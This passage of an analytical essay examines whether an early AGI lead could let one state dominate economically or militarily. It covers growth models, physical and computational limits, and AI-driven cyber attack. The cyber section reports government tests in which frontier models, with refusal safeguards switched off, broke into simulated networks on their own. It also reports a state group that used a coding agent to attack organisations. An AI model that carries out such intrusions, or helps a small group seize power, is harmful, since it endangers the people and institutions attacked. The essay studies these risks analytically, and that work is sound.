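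How far the leader gets ahead therefore depends on the fastest growth that is physically possible. In this example, the follower reaches each growth rate ten years after the leader. If neither economy can ever double faster than once every two years, the leader reaches that pace ten years early, doubles five extra times, and ends up 32 times as large as the follower. If the limit were one doubling every ten years, the leader would end up only twice as large. Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to become almost the whole world economy. He thinks doubling within weeks is plausible at the limits of technology, but notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

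Davidson then takes up objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so the bigger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, and the other 75 percent, trading freely together, would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's went from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

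No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps spread across the world, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chip-making machines to make them alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and the loss would soon be trivial if output were doubling every year. The leader might also get a favourable deal by threatening to stop trading, or it could separate from the others gradually.

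He finds the diffusion objection much harder to answer. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leaders had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a single graph of performance against computing used, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of any AI they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

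Commerce would spread the technology even without copying. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories on how to build better robots. Germany already has the factories and workers, and American AI companies would compete to sell the advice. He expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States even if America has a big lead in AI. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making sales that enrich the United States.

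Davidson sees two ways it might happen. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government, and block whatever trade it liked. Or the United States and its allies might deny AGI to authoritarian countries, as they already do with advanced chips. The same reasoning applies to a bloc led by China. Members of such a bloc would have to worry about precedent, because if 51 percent of the world economy can leave the other 49 percent behind, a little more than half of the winners could later do the same to the rest. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

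He tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. A country might also use space to make a large but temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country that captured most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead after everyone else had caught up technologically.

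The conditions are demanding, and the need for a large bloc makes the others harder to meet. A bloc producing more than half of world output contains many governments and thousands of firms that could each gain by selling to outsiders. Davidson also sets aside whether rivals would intervene militarily, and a much richer state would still face their nuclear weapons.

### Measuring whether a lead compounds

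Davidson's argument depends on how growth compares with copying, but he does not quantify the copying. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, does so in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot catch up. He tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they have deployed it (z), and their hardware, such as chips and data centres (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

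The gaps change over time as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β · min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ · max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The first term in each line (φ, ξ, ψ) is the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes if nothing else acts on it. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks as rivals copy the leader, and at −0.14 the technology gap would halve in about five years. A positive λ₁ means that the leader widens its lead by using AI to build better AI faster than leaking knowledge narrows it.

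The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. β is how strongly wide deployment improves AI, through the data and experience it yields, and ρ is how strongly better AI eases deployment. τ is how strongly a shortage of chips or power holds deployment back when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and only AI that is running generates experience. y is the gap in income, and μ is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware.

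When hardware is plentiful, a simple condition decides whether a lead grows. Suppose copying closes the technology gap, so that λ₁ is negative. The deployment gap holds steady when the push from better technology, ρx, equals its own decay. That makes z equal to ρx divided by the deployment decay rate. Put this into the first equation, and the technology gap grows only if

β × ρ > technology decay rate × deployment decay rate

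A lead can compound even when AI knowledge leaks freely, if deployment and improvement reinforce each other strongly enough. Sytsma illustrates this with invented scenarios.

| Scenario | β × ρ | Decay rates multiplied | Lead with plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Compounds |
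| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Compounds |

In the scaling wall scenario, decay is more than twelve times as strong as feedback, and the blocs return to parity. In the flywheel scenario, feedback is twenty times as strong as decay, and the lead compounds. The lead in the stable gap scenario would also compound with unlimited chips, but Sytsma assumes a hardware limit, which keeps it bounded over the 20 years he models.

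A hardware limit does not always rescue the follower. When hardware binds and investment responds quickly, the lead compounds if β × μ exceeds the technology decay rate times the difference between the hardware decay rate and μ. For the stable gap that is 0.01 against 0.015, and the lead fades. For the flywheel it is 0.09 against 0.02, so the lead still grows, because the leader spends its extra income on more hardware than the follower can afford. Sytsma calls this a moat. (He draws his hardware figures partly from how long chip plants and data centres take to build.)

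The flywheel's equations also imply a divergence in incomes unlike anything in economic history. With plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gap grows at a rate of about 70 percent a year, so the income ratio squares itself every year. A leader 1.5 times as rich as its rival would be 2.25 times as rich after one year, 5 times after two, 26 times after three and over 600 times after four. Limited hardware slows the squaring to once every four or five years. This happens because the equations keep the rates constant however wide the gap gets, whereas in practice a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catching up got stronger as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at a very large but finite size.

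### What 4,000 simulations show

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. He varied how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. He counted the runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

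| Head start | Investment | Blocs converge | Lead compounds, under 100 times | Lead reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The blocs converge in only about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start lasts. That seems to count against the sceptics, since even a three-month lead can begin a runaway. But in the middle column's runs, the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. Sytsma classes a lead as compounding by the direction of the feedback, and many compounding leads grow slowly.

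The rest depends heavily on one parameter, λ₁. When λ₁ is positive, the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs began with a self-widening gap. More than three-quarters of these reached a hundredfold gap, and they account for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that did. About one in eighteen of the remaining 1,500 or so runs also reached it, 80 through the hardware moat and 2 through the flywheel alone.

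The frequencies are therefore weak evidence of how likely a decisive economic advantage is, because they mostly reflect the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, and the upper end of that range is a guess. He started from estimates that automating AI research would speed up software progress three- to sixfold, took fourfold as typical, and assumed that half of the progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying. That gives about 0.5. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give about 0.1. The ranges for β and ρ, from 0 to 1, also favour the leader when hardware is plentiful. Their midpoints multiply to 0.25, while the decay rates he allows multiply to at most 0.11.

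The difference between the mechanisms survives these doubts. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years when AI improves itself, with some runs taking as little as three, and 14.5 years when it does not. The follower's chances of preventing that gap differ even more. In his simulations, the follower could obstruct the leader's research and access to hardware once the leader was five times as rich. Without self-improvement, the strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one, and the weak version in 30 percent. With self-improvement, the strong version worked in under 12 percent. A milder policy, limiting the leader's AI sales to other countries, worked in at most 19 percent of the runs without self-improvement and in fewer than 1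 percent of the runs with it. Acting earlier helped, especially against self-improving AI.

All the simulations assume that AI can fully replace human labour, so that each AI worker adds as much to output as the last and people never become a bottleneck. Today's evidence falls well short of showing this. The best agent fails on more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which covers only work that people can do remotely. Sytsma finds that if human labour stays essential to some tasks, each extra AI worker adds less to output, which weakens every feedback that runs through deployment. This effect disappears once AI does most of the work, so it may only postpone the runaway. He also assumes that the AI stays under control, and leaves out allies, third countries and trade in goods and services. Davidson expects much of the diffusion to come through such trade, as American companies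 sell AI services to firms abroad.

So far, the technology gap between countries does not appear to be widening on its own. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025 while under American export controls, appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public models. Sytsma cautions that countries with equally good models could still diverge in how widely they use them and how many chips they run them on. By that reasoning, the country that pulls ahead need not be the first to build AGI. He notes that China, with its record of deploying technology and building infrastructure at scale, might gain an economic advantage without leading at the frontier.

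## Limits set by factories, testing and uncertainty

A country with the best AI, willing generals and plenty of engineers can still have to wait for a chip plant to be built. Physical delays slow both the military and the economic route to dominance, since new weapons and a larger economy each need factories, power and machines. Building more factories would shorten some of these delays, but steps like flight trials take about as long regardless of the designer's skill. Some facts, such as which road an enemy column will take tomorrow, may be impossible to predict however good the AI is.

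### Chips, power and machines

Sytsma based the hardware side of his model on industry timelines in which a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to bring into service and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. On those timelines, if a state built AGI today and ordered a new chip plant on its advice, the plant would open in 30 months at the earliest. That is much longer than the three months by which the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public ones. The delay affects the AI as well as the weapons, because automated scientists run on chips. Until new plants open, the leader has to divide the chips it can get between AI research, weapons design and everything else.

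Robots are further from mass production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot output doubles about every three years on average, and finds that it cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Most components do not limit production. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a robot's joint move slowly, precisely and with force. The current supply of reducers would allow up to roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit.

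Even Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who expects AI to bring extremely fast industrial growth, expects the first years to be slow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he models what would happen if AGI arrived now and investors rushed to automate industry. They would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. Raw materials matter much less in his model, since mining is only about 1 percent of output. Oil is the one resource he expects to run short.

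War also uses up weapons. A force that starts with 200,000 drones, loses 5,000 a day and receives 1,000 a day from its factories will run out in 50 days. After that, it can use only what the factories deliver. A leading country with a stockpile but few factories would therefore need a short war, and a rival with more factories would have a reason to hold out.

### Work that more intelligence does not shorten

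Let s be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let a be the factor by which AI speeds it up. If the project originally took one unit of time, it now takes

total time = (1 − s) + s/a

Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law. A weapons programme might last ten years without AI, with seven years spent on cognitive work, such as design, analysis, software and paperwork, and three on making parts, running trials and setting up a production line. If AI does the cognitive work 100 times faster, those seven years shrink to less than four weeks, and the programme takes about 3.1 years. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would take three years. The table gives the programme's length in years for other values.

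| Share of work AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.05 | 5 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 3.07 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 99% | 1.09 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Once AI is fairly fast, the range of work it can do matters more than its speed. Suppose a project would take ten years without AI, and AI can do 70 percent of the work. Raising the speedup on that work from 10 times to 100 times saves less than eight months. Keeping the speedup at 10 times but extending AI to 90 percent of the work saves almost two years.

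Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of more than tenfold. However intelligent the AI is, the formula allows this only if AI can speed up tasks that account for more than 90 percent of the time military progress now takes. AI research might meet this condition, since nearly all of it happens on computers, although its experiments compete for chips. It is much harder to see how work on a new submarine would meet it.

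Economists use a similar idea for whole economies. They call a task a "weak link" if output depends on it and other tasks can't easily make up for it. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, work out what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), output is multiplied by

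(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the limit is 1/(1 − s), the same as in the time formula. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the weak links limit output more. They estimate that the cognitive work AI might take over accounts for about a third of GDP. With a σ of 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. With a σ of 3/4, output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with AGI.

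Jones and Tonetti also forecast growth as automation spreads. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this second forecast, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both forecasts rest partly on estimates of past automation that they obtained by querying ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

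Research also has bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. In his model, making the machines 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of the budget. That share falls as the machines improve, because the laboratory shifts spending to the human tasks that hold it back. If AI can do 70 percent of the tasks, bottlenecks are moderately strong (θ = −1 in his notation), and AI initially costs as much as people for the same work, a 1 percent improvement speeds up research by 0.7 percent. Once AI is 100 times more cost-effective, another 1 percent improvement adds only about 0.19 percent.

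Critics think these models understate AI's effects. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve all tasks through a single stock of knowledge, whereas firms would direct their research at their bottlenecks. Coey also suggests that AI in software engineering is becoming something like a digital worker. If investment can create more such workers, labour is no longer the input that grows slowly. Coey acknowledges that these are suggestions for a better model, and nobody has yet shown how much difference they would make.

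Binder objects that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people released from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. With a σ of 0.3, the formula above gives a gain of only 3.6 times, because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. Binder is right that people would move, at least over a few years, but this helps only where the shortage is of labour. It could provide more weld inspectors, for example, but it would not shorten a two-year endurance trial.

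Much of GDP consists of services such as teaching and nursing, which may be hard for AI to take over. These services are weak links that hold down growth in the economists' models, but a drone factory needs few of them. Binder therefore measures physical output instead of GDP, which seems the better choice for military purposes. The weak links that remain for weapons are trials, construction work and a few parts that are hard to make.

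Weak links can also help an attacker. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to break the chain. His examples are a hacked financial system and a virology laboratory. A state could therefore damage something its rival depends on before it could build a new army.

### What no intelligence can compute or know

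Some limits would remain even if factories were free. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, discusses limits from the laws of physics and from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several of the physical limits. Information cannot travel faster than light, erasing it takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much of it. These bounds are so far beyond present computers that they have little bearing on a contest in the next decade or two. The same work lists more ordinary limits that matter sooner. Moving matter takes time and energy, large simulations take time to run, and nobody can measure anything with perfect precision.

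Computational complexity could limit planning earlier. For many planning problems, such as matching aircraft to targets under a long list of conditions, the known exact methods can take twice as long for each item added. A computer 1,000 times faster could then handle only ten more items. Gwern, a writer on AI, replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this argument ignores the extra resources an AI could have and the large returns that small advantages in intelligence can bring. People already get by with approximate answers to these problems, and to win, an AI needs only a better approximation than its opponent's. So although complexity is a good reason to doubt that any plan would be perfect, it is a poor reason to expect that AI would plan no better than people.

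Chaos also limits prediction, because tiny differences in a chaotic system quickly grow into large ones. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that the atomic-scale uncertainty that physics guarantees can make the motion of much larger things unpredictable surprisingly soon, however intelligent the predictor is. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* answers that an AI could often control what it cannot predict. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast vibration will hold it upright. This reply probably works for much of engineering, but an enemy is harder to control because it is trying to be unpredictable.

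In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between lines of attack by tossing coins in a private room. The laws of physics may fix how a coin lands, but the AI lacks the information to work it out, so it cannot know the result until the order goes out. A defender who doesn't know which of three roads the enemy will use could still guard all three, with up to three times the troops, and a leading state with enough factories could produce the extra forces. Randomising therefore protects a weaker state best where even one wrong guess would be unacceptable to the leading state.

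Fearon also doubts that AGI could forecast single large events, such as whether the United States and China will fight a war in a given year. Too many hidden interactions affect the outcome, and their number grows as the forecast looks further ahead. There is also no record of similar events against which to test the forecasts. An air traffic system runs every day, so its managers can find out what works, but a surprise attack on a well-prepared rival would happen once. Planners could only simulate it beforehand, and a simulation rests on a great many assumptions. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve the simulations, but he argues that it would be very hard to tell whether the results had become more accurate or had become seriously misleading.

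This limits a government's confidence more than the AI's ability. The AI might be right that an attack would succeed, but its government would have to decide whether to believe it. A cautious government would probably hold back, though a frightened or reckless one might not. Geist makes a stronger claim about one task. He thinks no computer could combine data from many sensors well enough to find a rival's nuclear forces for a disarming strike.

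Fearon's last limit is that carrying out a new military idea means changing what thousands of people do each day, and those people want different things and know things they would rather not share. By contrast, once an AI solves a well-defined problem, such as how a protein folds, a new drug may follow quickly. Fearon points to two results in the theory of collective choice, which apply to any method, including one designed by an AI. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows, roughly, that no voting rule can guarantee honest votes.

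These theorems are weaker evidence about armies than they first appear. Arrow's theorem assumes that no single person dictates the result, but military commanders give orders and don't need to combine everyone's preferences. They do need honest reports from subordinates, who may hide a failed trial or exaggerate what their unit can do. This problem would shrink if machines replaced most of the subordinates, as advocates of an industrial explosion expect.

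### Robots that build robots

Advocates reply that the slow share of the work is not fixed. AI can run trials in simulation, saving the real ones for the designs most likely to pass, and can convert existing factories instead of building new ones. Suppose the three slow years in the ten-year programme are two years of trials and one year setting up a production line. If simulation halves the trials, and converting a car plant halves the work on the line, the programme takes about 19 months instead of 37. That is a large gain, but 19 months is still about six times as long as a three-month lead. Simulation will help most where the physics is well understood and engineers have plenty of old test data, as with the airflow over a wing, and least with an entirely new kind of weapon or the enemy's reaction to one.

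Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes how the whole economy might overcome its physical limits in three stages. In the first, AI tells each human worker what to do and how to do it better, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and fully automatic factories build the parts for more robots and factories. With current physical technology, this system could copy itself about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology uses tiny machines to assemble structures at a very small scale.

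Binder reached a similar figure for the second stage by another method. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of each industry's equipment and buildings. John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow, and Binder applied this method to an American economy in which machines do all the work. Output doubled in about a year, or in well under two years once he included construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of total output.

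The rate is so high because the automated economy can reinvest nearly everything it makes. Americans now consume about four-fifths of output because there would be no workers for many more factories. Robots remove that obstacle, and a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if people consumed half of output, the economy would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, and he thinks the true rate would be higher. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, he also defended roughly annual doubling under heavy regulation.

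He answers the objection that AGI would diffuse slowly by saying that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years' delay hardly matters beside that uncertainty. This is reasonable in a long-run economic forecast, but not in a contest between two countries, where a few years is all the follower needs. He also argues that regulation would fail because production would move to whichever state or country allowed it, which seems more plausible over a decade than over two years.

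The tables record what an industry bought and treat the whole industry as one producer. They do not show whether a single foreign firm is the only maker of an essential machine, as ASML is for the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, or whether one part, like the robot's reducer, is in short supply. The average industry could therefore double in a year while the slowest component takes much longer. Binder also relies on the claim that an AI able to do every remote job could run a robot. He argues that the hardware is good enough because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled manipulators since the 1940s. This is a fair argument about the hardware, but the claim that the AI would control it as well as a person does is an inference from other skills.

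Forethought's first stage is harder to reconcile with Binder's results. Binder finds that total production takes several years to double during the build-out, while Forethought has it rising tenfold within a few years. Much of the difference probably arises because Binder holds technology at 2017 methods, whereas Forethought allows AI to make every worker and process more productive. Binder's figure is a better guide to what AI could do with existing methods. Growth as fast as Forethought's would require AI to find large improvements and workers to adopt them quickly.

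Even the fast growth estimates do not by themselves make a short lead decisive. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production. A one-year head start gives twice as much, and a three-month head start only 19 percent more. A follower that began with twice as much industry would cancel a full year of the leader's advantage. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a case for output doubling every week, which would make a three-month lead worth a factor of about 8,000. But Forethought expects only yearly doubling from current physical technology, so the leader would first need time to reach that speed. They also discuss whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one, because such states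 might build faster.

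## Cyber attack, which needs few factories

Cyber attack avoids most of the delays that slow other weapons, because an AI model that can break into networks is nearly a finished weapon. Its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and a failed attempt may cost only a few hundred dollars. An intelligence agency with a hacking unit would need no new bases and little new doctrine. Shutting down a rival's forces by hacking is the hardest to dismiss of the several advantages that Aschenbrenner expects the leader to gain within months.

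Slow organisations delay a leader's use of most new weapons, which protects its rivals, but in cyber conflict they mainly delay the defender. One capable team can mount an attack, but defence requires thousands of offices to install updates, retire old equipment and let automated tools change systems that people depend on. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

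Suppose the leader needs one month to turn a new model into attacks, and the follower, once it has an equal model, needs ten months to repair its networks with it. A six-month lead then gives a 15-month window of superiority under the formula.

### Reasons to doubt that hacking could disable a great power

Weisiger thinks cyber conflict is where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. But he thinks fighting a cyberwar more effectively falls far short of leaving an enemy defenceless. States already air gap some critical systems, keeping them physically separate from outside networks, and he thinks an AI would have no reliable way around this. He adds that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use all its tools.

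The record of past attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because skilled hackers have been scarce and AI could change that. The argument about air gaps is stronger. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But somebody probably had to carry it in, and preparing an attack on that one plant took years. AI would not make recruiting an insider much quicker. Air gaps protect only part of a country, however. Ports, payment systems and railways can't go long without exchanging data with the outside.

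In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also argues that better AI helps defenders, because tools that find flaws in a rival's systems find one's own as well. He adds that when each side has reason to suspect that the other has tampered with its systems, neither can be sure that its weapons and communications will work in a war, which makes starting one riskier.

Both arguments are strongest when the two sides have similar capabilities. A leader with better tools can check its own systems more thoroughly than its rival can, so it has less reason to doubt them. Doubt can also make a government more likely to attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its deterrent is about to fail.

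### What the 2026 tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, and its designers planted a way in. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

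Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range so far, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, the NCSC reviewed the design, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the range in every run they completed.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
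|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its cyber ranges before.

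Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with hacking. This matters a good deal for judging what a criminal with a subscription could do, but hardly at all for a contest between states, because a government working with the developer could have them switched off too. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. This is a moderate limitation, because intelligence services often get such a foothold by other means.

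The lack of a security team matters most, because Zero Energy had automated controls but nobody watching the network and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore did not measure whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do lasting damage. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing the test does not show how much further the models could go.

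Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, also found a sharp increase, but with a clearer limit. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. It consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On a separate set of small tasks, its score for vulnerability research rose from 85 to 100 percent, while its score for evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent. A state would need to evade detection to stay inside a rival's network for months, and these scores suggest this ability is improving more slowly than the ability to break in.

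### Patching against attack

A software patch protects users only once they install it. Suppose researchers use AI to audit a program that millions of websites run, find a critical flaw and report it to the developers. If news of the flaw leaks before the patch is ready, the developers have to finish it and website owners have to install it before attackers with AI of their own can exploit the flaw. Owners who can't update in time may have to take their sites offline.

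Defenders did well in the first months of this kind of race. In September 2026 Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This supports Fearon's point that tools for finding flaws in an adversary's software also find flaws in one's own. But defenders benefit only when friendly researchers find a flaw first and report it. A government that found it first could keep it secret and use it against a few chosen targets, in attacks that might never be counted.

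Attackers can also learn about flaws from the patches that fix them. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leader has an awkward choice over software that both countries use. If it publishes a fix, the follower can use its weaker AI to work out the flaw and attack whoever updates late. If it keeps the flaw secret for its own attacks, its own companies stay exposed, because it can quietly repair its military systems but not every bank and hospital.

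How thorough the repairs must be is easy to underestimate. Suppose a barrier, such as the boundary of a network, has n flaws. The defender finds and fixes a share d of them in time, and the attacker has a chance a of finding and using any given one. If these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker gets through is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ

The table below shows the results for 100 flaws and an attacker who can use 30 percent of them. The last column assumes the attacker must pass three such barriers in a row, each with its own flaws.

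| Flaws fixed in time | Chance of passing one barrier | Chance of passing three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 95% | 78% | 47% |
| 99% | 26% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

Fixing 90% of flaws achieves almost nothing, while fixing 99% nearly stops an attacker at a network with several barriers. AI could help defenders get from 90% to 99%. AISI reported that a frontier model found a five-step attack through a misconfigured cloud system for under £150, a path that routine review would probably have missed. OpenAI gives vetted defenders less restricted versions of its models (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

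The independence assumption leaves out the effect of a lead. If attacker and defender use equally good models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the defender will do better than the table shows. A leader's better model will find flaws that the follower's model misses, and those flaws will stay open however diligent the follower is.

### How long a lead lasts

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. An earlier comparison, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both gaps are somewhat longer than the three months by which Raschka found Chinese models trailing in general ability. They are only rough guides to the gap between governments, because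 China may have stronger unreleased models and the leading American laboratories certainly do.

Half a year can matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network. Four months later AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting, so the true difference may be smaller. Even so, the change from failure to success took less time than the lead Epoch AI measured.

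The follower may be able to attack with the leader's models before its own catch up. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack around thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. A leader can restrict access to its models, but it would lose sales and probably still miss some disguised users.

### From access to strategic effect

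Getting into a network gives an attacker the chance to do harm. To influence a war, the attacker must usually stay inside until the right moment and then cause damage that lasts long enough for armed forces to exploit.

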